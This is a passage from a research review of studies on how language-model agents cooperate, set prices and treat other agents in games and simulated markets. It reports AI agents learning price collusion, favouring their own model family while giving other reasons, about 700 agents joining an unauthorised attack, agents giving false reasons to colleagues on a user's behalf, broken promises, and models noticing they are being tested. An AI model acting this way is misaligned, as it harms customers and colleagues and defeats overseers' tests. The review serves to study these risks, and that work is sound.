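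Both studies used small networks built for these games, not language models. Advantage Alignment applies a related idea to language models. When an agent has recently done well, training makes it more likely to take actions that also benefit its partner, and when the agent has done badly, training makes it more likely to take actions that hurt its partner. The trained agents cooperate with cooperators and withhold cooperation from greedy players.

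The averages in the table above also suggest which agents would spread if agents met at random and users copied the higher earners. Summed-score agents would die out because they would always earn less than own-score agents in a mixed population. Reciprocal agents would earn more than own-score agents once they reached about 10% of the population. Below that share, they would meet too few of their own kind to offset their losses to own-score agents.

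However, reciprocal training is not yet reliable. Two of the eight Qwen runs ended in greedy play, and all three attempts with an OLMo model broke down. The method also needs both players' scores during training, which a developer has when its own agents play each other but not when they play a competitor's.

### Sellers trained by reinforcement learning

Between sellers, cooperation means keeping prices high, so a reward that produces reciprocity could harm customers. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, trained small language models to set prices in a market with two sellers. They ran the direct test of collusion that Keppo and colleagues had left out. They copied a running market, forced one seller in the copy to cut its price for one period, and compared its rival's response with what happened in the original.

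Most of the runs used a Qwen model with only 0.6 billion parameters. Before training, it priced so far above the most profitable level that it earned 13% of the competitive profit. During training, each price received credit for the seller's later profits as well as its immediate ones, so the model could in principle learn to punish. The outcome depended on the training partner. The table shows what typically happened when two copies of the trained agent met:

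| Training partner | Profit compared with competition | Response to a 10% price cut |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of itself | About the same | None |
| A seller that copied its last price | 1.50 times | None |
| A seller that often undercut it | 1.49 times | Matched the cut in full |

An agent trained against copies of itself learned to set its prices a fixed amount above its costs, ignoring its rival. Customers benefited because its prices were much lower than before training.

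The seller that copied the agent's last price made undercutting unprofitable, so the agent learned to keep its price high. But it never learned to deter other sellers from undercutting it. Two such agents charged almost exactly the price that would maximise their joint profit, yet either could have gained by undercutting the other.

The third partner repeatedly cut its price by 10% to 25% unless the agent punished it with a costly price war. The agent never learned to punish the cuts this way and matched them instead. When two such agents met, matching could make a 10% cut unprofitable, which fits the economists' definition of collusion. This happened in only four of nine training runs, and cuts of up to 5% were still profitable.

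Both kinds of pair earned about 50% more than competing sellers, so profits alone could not have revealed this difference. In a separate trading game, some agents earned as much as a cartel simply because they always ordered the amount shown in their prompt, which they also did when they had no rival.

The agents failed to learn the price war because they hardly ever tried it. In each run, they tried it only 5 to 23 times in about 40,000 responses to a price cut. When Tran and Yu forced the agent to wage a price war in one response out of ten, it learned to do so in every run, but mostly only in situations like those where they had forced it. An older kind of learning algorithm, which tries every available price, learned the price war in 49 of 50 runs but needed 30 times as much experience.

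Without such training, only one of nine prompted pricing agents, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, punished undercutting. It matched a 10% price cut in full but reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions. It mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46% of its responses. The other models did so in up to 16% of theirs but never retaliated.

The trained models were far smaller than those companies would deploy, so the rate of four in nine runs is weak evidence about real markets. The companies' agents would probably still be shaped by their training partners, because any agent that learns by trial and error can only learn from what happens during training. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026), a study of games with hidden roles, likewise reports that the effect of reinforcement learning on social behavior depended on the reward. A company that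 trains a pricing agent against rivals that match its prices could end up with an agent that keeps prices high, even if nobody at the company intended this.

### How models treat other models

Companies deploy models that have been through several kinds of training, so their conduct has to be tested separately. Cassel and colleagues, who work at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, tested five models (Kimi K3, Grok 4.3, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8) in seven settings. In one, the model managed a second agent that received abusive comments on its code. In another, it shared a queue of computing jobs with an agent that could not start work unless the model gave up some of its places. In a third, the model's task was to design experiments that might be unpleasant for the model they would be run on.

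The researchers counted behavior consistent with "welfare regard", which means considering, for another agent's own sake, how that agent might benefit or be harmed. Claude showed it in 38% of cases on average and the other models in 27% to 32%. The ranking changed with the setting. Grok almost never comforted another agent but was the most willing to give up its own computing jobs. Gemini most often offered practical help to an agent struggling with a proof, and Kimi most often offered encouragement.

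The models' behavior also depended on their relationship to the other agent. Claude, Gemini and GPT comforted an agent they managed in 43% of cases on average, but supported a fellow worker in only 14%.

Claude helped less as the downsides of helping grew. In one test, it could step in when one agent was abusing another, but doing so would leave other conversations unreviewed. It always intervened when fewer than three would go unreviewed, and intervened less often as the number rose towards 200. This result comes from the three of six conversations in which that number made any difference.

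Claude and Gemini also favoured models from their own families, while Grok treated other Grok models worse. In a resource-sharing test, Claude helped GPT-5.5 in 51% of cases when researchers labelled it as Opus 4.8, but helped the real Opus 4.8 in only 15% when they labelled it as GPT-5.5. Claude seldom gave the label as a reason. It usually described sharing with models labelled as Claude as efficient, and said it refused others because it needed to focus on its own task.

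Cassel and colleagues stress that they measured apparent concern and cannot show what caused it. A model may be imitating human manners, avoiding distressing text, or assuming all the agents share a goal. The researchers also had to guess what would be good or bad for a model, if anything is.

Whatever the motive, these results are hard to reconcile with the idea that capable models only ever maximise their own payoff. Recent models that almost always defect in one-shot games sometimes give up computing time for another agent. However, the models were instructed to maximise their points in the games, whereas in these settings they were given ordinary work.

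People can be worse off when agents help each other more. An agent that gives away its place in a queue may cause its principal to miss a deadline. A lender's agent that favours its own model family would treat customers unfairly if their agents came from other families. In the Hugging Face incident, about 700 agents joined an unauthorised attack. Cassel and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, which evaluates AI models. It found that the agents joined out of "a general inclination to help their peers", but the cause remains disputed.

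Written principles alone do not remove this problem. *Genuine question*, a forum post, quotes an Anthropic report on training Claude to have a "prosocial disposition" that carries over to new situations. Opus 4.8 scored highest for welfare regard but also joined price-fixing agreements in Andon Labs' simulated market. Helping another seller and protecting customers can require opposite choices, so a general tendency to be helpful does not determine which choice an agent will make.

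### Comparing models over time

By 2026, reasoning models and other models no longer differed in the one-shot games of Tewolde and colleagues, because recent models of both types almost always defected. These games can't show a further decline, since cooperation is already close to zero.

Other kinds of cooperation show no consistent trend. In Yadav and colleagues' shared task, where agents lost nothing by helping, results varied widely between developers and between models from the same developer. In Andon Labs' market, price-fixing by Anthropic's models rose and fell within five months.

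The shared task covered only eight models, too few to establish a trend. Researchers would need about 85 to have a good chance of detecting a moderate correlation of −0.3 between capability and cooperation. Even 85 would be enough only if the models were independent, but models from one developer share data and training methods.

Comparisons over time are even harder when the tests change. In the experiments by Liu, Du and colleagues, one version of Nemotron-Cascade cooperated 58% of the time when shown two past rounds and 39% when shown forty. That difference is larger than most changes between its training stages. The choice of test can also reverse a comparison. In the public goods game, models that had completed the last training stage contributed 8.6 points more than the previous versions in one-shot decisions, but 0.8 points less in repeated play.

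Measures of capability are inconsistent too. Yadav and colleagues used Chatbot Arena, but a model could rank highly there because it writes clearly, even if it isn't good at predicting other agents or noticing when defection would give it a higher payoff. Release dates are a poor substitute, because companies keep releasing small, cheap models alongside large ones. A better study would first check whether each model can calculate the payoffs of the game it will play.

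### Will the pattern last?

The best argument that the pattern will persist is that incentives favor it. Developers mostly train and sell models to complete tasks for one user, and training models to maximize their own score produced greedy play in every model family that Piche and colleagues tried. Users choose agents that win for them and rarely see the harm to others. More capable agents should find more ways to gain at other people's expense and carry out selfish instructions more skilfully. Reciprocity offers little protection when two agents deal with each other only once, and agents that cooperate unconditionally lose to greedy ones.

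The pattern may not last, because training has easily changed how much models cooperate, and some users have reason to want cooperative agents. One stage of instruction training raised Nemotron-Cascade's cooperation by almost 15 points, and training with varied partners led self-interested learners to cooperate. A company that runs a hundred copies of an agent on one project sees their combined output and will notice if they withhold information from each other. A supplier may refuse to deal with an agent known for breaking agreements. When Piche and colleagues trained a self-interested agent against a reciprocal one, it learned to cooperate because it could not earn more by being greedy.

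The evidence favours the second case on capability alone, since cooperation has sometimes risen and sometimes fallen as models improved. The first case is more convincing for one-off dealings between agents acting for strangers, where the user sees only the gain and the other side cannot respond.

To help separate the two forecasts, developers could save versions of their strongest models from before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming, then have both play the same games without telling them to maximise their points. If models from several developers cooperated less after this training, and later training stages did not restore cooperation, the pattern would look durable.

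Researchers could also run the same tests, with the same scripted partners, on every major release. If cooperation fell in nine of ten comparisons between successive releases, chance would be an unlikely explanation, since random changes would produce at least nine falls only about 1% of the time.

Marketplaces have evidence about users that laboratories lack, so they could check whether agents that break agreements gain or lose customers over several months. If such agents keep gaining customers, commercial pressure could preserve the pattern even after developers learn to train cooperative models. Marketplaces should compare agents that meet the same partners repeatedly with agents that meet new ones each time, because a bad reputation can reduce an agent's business only if the next partner knows about it.

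## Which findings are too artificial to extrapolate

Until marketplaces publish evidence of that kind, forecasts about deployed agents rest mostly on laboratory tests, which differ from deployment in eight main ways. Experimenters often tell a model to maximise its own payoff. They use textbook games that it may recognise. The players usually will not interact again, cannot make enforceable agreements, and run on copies of the same model. No real principal gains or loses anything. Developers have often replaced the models by the time the results attract attention, and some models show signs of detecting that they are being tested.

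These differences matter only if they change the result. Researchers have checked several of them by altering one feature and keeping the rest.

### Goals, roles and layout

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of stating a goal. Six copies of a model each start with 40 units and can pay 0, 2 or 4 of them into a shared pot in each of ten rounds. If the pot ends below 120 units, a catastrophe destroys everyone's savings with a known probability. If each copy pays an equal share of the target, 20 units, each keeps 20. If nobody pays, each keeps an average of 36 units when the risk is 10%, but only 4 when it is 90%. The group should therefore pay only when the risk is above 50%.

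Four of the five models contributed roughly an equal share at every risk level above zero. Four of the five also contributed when there was no risk. Those zero-risk contributions were wasted and can't be counted as generosity, because the pot returned nothing to anyone.

The original prompt called the loss a "disaster" and said the group "must" reach the target, but switching to neutral wording changed little. Most models paid less at zero risk when told that only their own cash mattered, so an instruction to maximise one's payoff partly produces the result. Agents without such an instruction may not show the near-total defection that Tewolde and colleagues saw with one.

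Several models correctly identified which choice paid better at each risk level, but their payments hardly changed with the risk. Only GPT-5.6 Luna, when given the selfish goal, paid little at low risk and an equal share at high risk. Testing whether a model can calculate payoffs therefore does not show whether it will act on them.

Deployed agents also have roles, which bare games leave out. In *When Identity Overrides Incentives*, Manoranjan and Gaikwad (2026) had small open models play an industrialist, a government, an activist and a citizen in 53 environmental scenarios. In 12 of these, the stable outcome was for everyone to act selfishly. The researchers varied whether agents received a description of their role's motives and whether they saw the full payoff table.

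Groups with role descriptions almost never reached the selfish outcome, even when they could see the payoffs. Without role descriptions but with visible payoffs, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model reached it in 90% of runs and a 7-billion-parameter version in 65%. The Llama and Mistral models did not reach it under any condition.

The other 41 scenarios count against the idea that the role descriptions were masking an ability to choose rationally from the payoffs. In those scenarios, clean production and regulation were the stable outcome. Without role descriptions, the larger Qwen model reached that outcome in 96% of runs when the payoffs were hidden, but in only 17% when they were visible. A model that was good at calculating from the payoff table should have done well when it could see the table. The model may have struggled with the table's 16 combinations of actions, or seeing the numbers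 may have made it more likely to choose options that looked selfish.

The layout of an instruction can change how much a model cooperates. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 with an instruction to be strategic and maximise its payoff, written as a paragraph, a bulleted list or a table. In a ten-round prisoner's dilemma between two copies of the model, cooperation was 76 percentage points lower with the list than with the paragraph. That equals the gap between GPT-4o and o1 in Li and Shirado's public goods game. Layout had a similar effect on Claude Haiku 4.5 (77 points), a smaller one on Gemini 2.5 Flash (36 points) and almost none on DeepSeek V3.2 (1 point). Describing the game in moral terms raised cooperation, while changing how past rounds were displayed mostly shifted it by less than 10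 points.

### Familiar games and altered payoffs

A model that has read thousands of pages about the prisoner's dilemma may be repeating what it read. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, tested this by disguising the game in steps. Copies of older open models played 50 rounds and answered without reasoning first. The table shows how often they cooperated:

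| Version of the game | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named as the prisoner's dilemma | 2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Name removed | 51% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Name removed, payoffs rescaled | 100% | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Choices renamed "Circle" and "Square" | 72% | 52% | 36% | 47% |

The rescaling doubled every payoff and added one, which leaves the incentives unchanged. The three larger models almost always cooperated as long as one of the choices was called "Cooperate". The smallest model's defection seems to have depended on recognising the game by name.

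The models did not play skillfully with neutral labels either. In 48 randomly generated games with the same labels, Qwen2.5-72B came close to an equilibrium in 42% and Llama-3-70B in none.

However, the word "cooperate" cannot explain Li and Shirado's 2025 result. They never named the prisoner's dilemma and called the choices "Option A" and "Option B", yet GPT-4o still cooperated 95 times out of 100. Affonso labelled the choices with random pairs of letters and still found large differences between developers. A model might recognise the game from its payoffs alone, and a new story or less familiar rules would test this better than new labels. Affonso planned to compare cover stories but did not do so at scale.

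Removing one artificial feature can leave another in place. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) hid the game's name and called the choices blue and yellow, but told the models to maximise their payoff.

*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) reports that multiplying all payoffs by the same number affects how language models play, although it should not affect a player who only compares payoffs. It also reports that the effect depends strongly on the language of the prompt. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025), models that did well in English often did badly in Vietnamese, and vice versa. With very small payoffs in Vietnamese, Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to have misread the numbers and maximised the penalties it was supposed to minimise.

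Llama-3.3-70B behaved so differently in two set-ups that either result alone would give a false picture of the model. It contributed 94% of its tokens in *Corrupted by Reasoning*. In Affonso's cooperation games, it cooperated 14% of the time after its partner cooperated and 22% after its partner defected. The rules, labels and partners all differed, so nobody can tell which mattered most.

### Partners, promises and the future

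*The Memory Curse* found that reasoning's effect on cooperation depended on whether players could see earlier rounds. In a prisoner's dilemma without that history, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B earned 117 points with reasoning and 188 without it. When it could see even one past round, it earned 200 points in both conditions. Llama-3.3-70B showed the same pattern in a public goods game. A one-shot test could therefore show a harmful effect of reasoning that disappears in repeated dealings, such as those between a buyer and a regular supplier. The effect doesn't always disappear, however. Over ten rounds, o1 kept contributing only about 20% of the time even though it saw the result of each round.

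When players know that a round is the last, they have no future rounds to consider. In Affonso's study, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half of the time in each of the first nine rounds of a ten-round game and never in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the tenth round, compared with 10% to 20% for people in similar experiments. A one-shot game also has no later rounds, so it could make Gemini 3 Pro look like a model that never cooperates.

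One-shot games also usually leave out promises. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), Qwen broke 13% of its 143 explicit promises, while Grok deceived others in fewer than 1% of cases. Cooperation rates don't capture this behavior. By that measure both look like poor partners, since groups of Grok agents cooperated only 16% of the time and groups of Qwen agents never did. Enforcement matters too, since contracts had a large effect in the experiments by Tewolde and colleagues.

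Testing a model only against copies of itself can hide weaknesses. Any two of Lekeas and Stamatopoulos's larger models cooperated fully, but when each was paired with Llama-3-8B, which nearly always defected, both sides ended up defecting almost every time.

Huynh and colleagues placed each model in a group with five scripted partners. The group could not reach its target if the partners never contributed, and would reach it without the model's help if they always contributed the maximum. Contributing nothing was best in both cases, but no model consistently did so.

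Another weakness appeared in mixed groups. Six players who each pay 2 units a round reach the target of 120 exactly. If one of them pays nothing in the last round, the pot ends at 118. With a 90% risk of losing what they have left, each of the others then keeps 2 units on average instead of 20. A model's perfect record in groups of its own copies is therefore weak evidence of what happens when one member behaves differently.

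### Real principals and old models

Agents can still be deceptive when the payoffs are removed. *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) simulated an office in which agents assigned staff to two tasks. Two employees, Alice and Carol, had privately said they would not work with Bob because of harassment, but one of them had to. The agents were told to handle the staffing and keep confidences, and were never told to deceive. Of 140 agents running on open models, 135 tried to keep their employee away from Bob, and 107 of those gave false or misleading reasons.

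In another version, Alice's agent could accept a colleague's meeting request and then cite that meeting as a reason not to meet Bob. To see whether Alice's wish to avoid Bob was the cause, the researchers removed it. Her agent then moved or declined the colleague's meeting in 58 of 62 runs, although some of the same models had said the meeting couldn't be moved before the wish was removed.

The agents were protecting an invented user rather than maximising their own points, so their task was closer to a delegate's work than a public goods game is. But the researchers had ruled out most honest solutions and had another agent keep asking for reasons, so the figure of 107 out of 135 does not predict how often office assistants will mislead colleagues. Project Deal is unusual because owners handed over real goods.

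The age of the models also limits the evidence, because a new release can behave quite differently from its predecessor. Cooperation fell across releases of OpenAI's small models and rose across releases of Google's. Results also do not carry over between models of the same generation. In Affonso's tests, Anthropic's small Haiku models cooperated about 39% of the time and its larger models about 70%. Tests of the large model are therefore a poor guide for a company that deploys the small one to save money.

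### Signs that a model knows it is in a test

Li and Shirado's prompt opened with "You are participating in a study". Other researchers try to hide this, with mixed success.

*Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (Perrault and Wilder, 2026) uses an invented platform where each copy of a model pays 10 credits a round for its computing and shuts down if its balance falls below zero. The model chooses work packages that determine how much it and another model can earn. GLM 5.3 mentioned that it might be in a test in 19% of its responses, and in 46% when the researchers told it about the test. The figures for Claude Fable 5.1 were 4% and 29%. GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned the possibility in 4 of 400 responses.

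A model may notice a test without writing about it, so these rates are probably underestimates. They also do not measure whether suspecting a test changed any choice. Perrault and Wilder doubt that any single set of results from their platform would predict behavior elsewhere, because a different framing or suggested role can change behavior dramatically.

The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) separates suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the surroundings. More realistic surroundings cannot make a task believable if nobody yet gives it to deployed models. A model may suspect that an invitation to join a cartel is a test, however realistic the simulated shop is, but it probably won't suspect an order for printer paper. Results from tests of routine purchasing should therefore carry over to deployment better than results from tests of dramatic misconduct.

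Taraz and colleagues cite a UK AI Security Institute incident report about agents that repeatedly reasoned they might be in a simulation while acting on the real internet. A model's behavior when it believes nobody can be hurt may therefore matter outside the laboratory too.

### What happened to "calculated greed" in people

Li and Shirado took the phrase "spontaneous giving and calculated greed" from a 2012 paper by David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak. In one of its experiments, people in an anonymous four-person public goods game had to decide within ten seconds or wait at least ten seconds before deciding. Among those who kept to the time limit, the quick group contributed about 15 percentage points more. The researchers concluded that people's first impulse is to cooperate and that reflection makes them greedier.

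In 2017, Bouwmeester, Verkoeijen and colleagues published the combined results of 21 laboratories that had repeated this experiment. Among people who obeyed the time limit, the quick group again gave more, by about 10 points. But roughly two thirds of the quick group had missed the deadline, and when the researchers counted everyone, the difference vanished (−0.4 points). People who answer within ten seconds probably differ from those who don't, so excluding the slow ones from the quick group made the two groups less comparable.

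The comparison between GPT-4o and o1 has a similar flaw, since the two models differ in more than how long they take to answer.

The 21 laboratories all used one type of game, so their result, though careful, does not settle how reflection affects people in other situations. For language models, the choice of game changes both the size of the effect and the ranking of developers. Across four pairs of models in Li and Shirado's study, reasoning lowered contributions in the public goods game by 6 to 98 percentage points and giving in the dictator game by 8 to 21 points. The OpenAI pair changed far more than the Claude pair in the public goods game but slightly less in the dictator game. A researcher who ran only one of these games could have reached a confident but misleading conclusion about either company.

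### Why simple games are still useful

Simple games isolate the effect of a single change. They also separate strategic reasoning from the difficulty of coping with a complicated environment, as Willis and colleagues argue. Their games were small enough to check each strategy against all 5,461 possible histories of up to six rounds with three opponents, an exhaustive check that nobody could do for a week of trading on an office messaging system.

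Simple games also expose habits. The zero-risk test of Huynh and colleagues is as artificial as any, but because paying could not help anyone, the payments showed that models were following a routine. In a realistic budget negotiation, the same payments might have looked like prudence or goodwill.

Perrault and Wilder propose using controlled choices to find out why agents cooperate. Researchers could vary whether the other agent will learn who helped it. If a model helps less when its help will stay secret, its help depended partly on the prospect of getting something in return. These tests could help explain why agents cooperated in the Hugging Face incident.

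A single clear failure in a game refutes the claim that a model never fails in that way, but it cannot show how often the failure will happen elsewhere. Ye and colleagues would require modest checks for exploratory studies, stronger checks for causal claims, and the strongest for policy advice.

### Sorting the main findings

By that standard, few of the main findings support a forecast, and those that do mostly predict a direction and not an amount:

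| Finding | What it supports | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Enforceable contracts make self-interested agents cooperate more | Direction probably carries over | Theory predicts it, and the same models changed when researchers added contracts |
| A stronger agent gets its principal better terms | Direction probably carries over | Random assignment in a market with real goods showed it, and several simulations agree |
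| A few patient sellers keep prices high without messages | Direction probably carries over | Short-sighted sellers charged the competitive price, and simpler software raised margins at German petrol stations |
| Reasoning makes a model stop cooperating | It can happen | Qwen3-30B stopped, Claude 3.7 Sonnet barely changed and o3-mini contributed more |
| Agents withhold information they could share freely | It can happen | Models differed widely, and the prompt did not explain that senders keep a copy |
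| Agents drain a reserve they depend on | It can happen | They could not talk, and extra reasoning largely solved the problem for one model |
| Agents form cartels and break promises | It can happen | There were few games, and price-fixing came and went between releases |
| Agents mislead others for their user without instructions to do so | It can happen | The researchers blocked most honest solutions |
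| Exact rates, such as 96% for GPT-4o and 20% for o1 | Do not extrapolate | Layout alone can shift cooperation by 76 points |
| More capable models cooperate less in general | Do not extrapolate | Trends differ by developer and by type of cooperation |
| Larger models overload shared services more often | Do not extrapolate | The runs also differed in assigned personalities and randomness |
| Models that cooperate with copies will cooperate in mixed groups | Do not extrapolate | One defecting partner can end the cooperation |

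Even the first three findings hold only under certain conditions. Contracts, for instance, help only if someone can detect a breach.

### A company choosing a purchasing agent

Suppose a company is choosing between two agents to buy its office furniture. In a one-shot public goods game, the first nearly always contributed and the second seldom did. The company may infer that, under that prompt, the first was more willing to give up points for strangers. This would be relevant if the agent had to decide whether to pay into a pooled order with firms it would never deal with again. Even then, the company should repeat the test with its own instructions in several layouts.

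The game does not show which agent will get cheaper desks or honour an order, because it involves neither haggling nor promises.

Project Deal is more informative. The company can infer from it that the choice of model can affect prices, and that its staff may not notice when they get a worse deal. Buyers with the stronger model saved about a fifth of the median price, but the company can't count on the same discount on furniture, because the sellers were colleagues selling used goods and every agent was a Claude model. A furniture dealer knows its costs, sells every day and may use an agent trained to bargain.

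The company could learn more by having both agents renegotiate last year's orders against sellers' agents from several developers, and checking every factual claim they make. It could then assign small real orders to the two agents at random. The number of orders needed depends on how much the price gap between the agents varies. If the gap's standard deviation is 20% of the price, about 125 simulated orders, each negotiated by both agents, would give a good chance of detecting an average saving of 5%.

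The real orders should include regular suppliers and run for several months. A supplier that feels cheated in March may charge more in June, and a one-shot game or week-long market would end too soon to show this.
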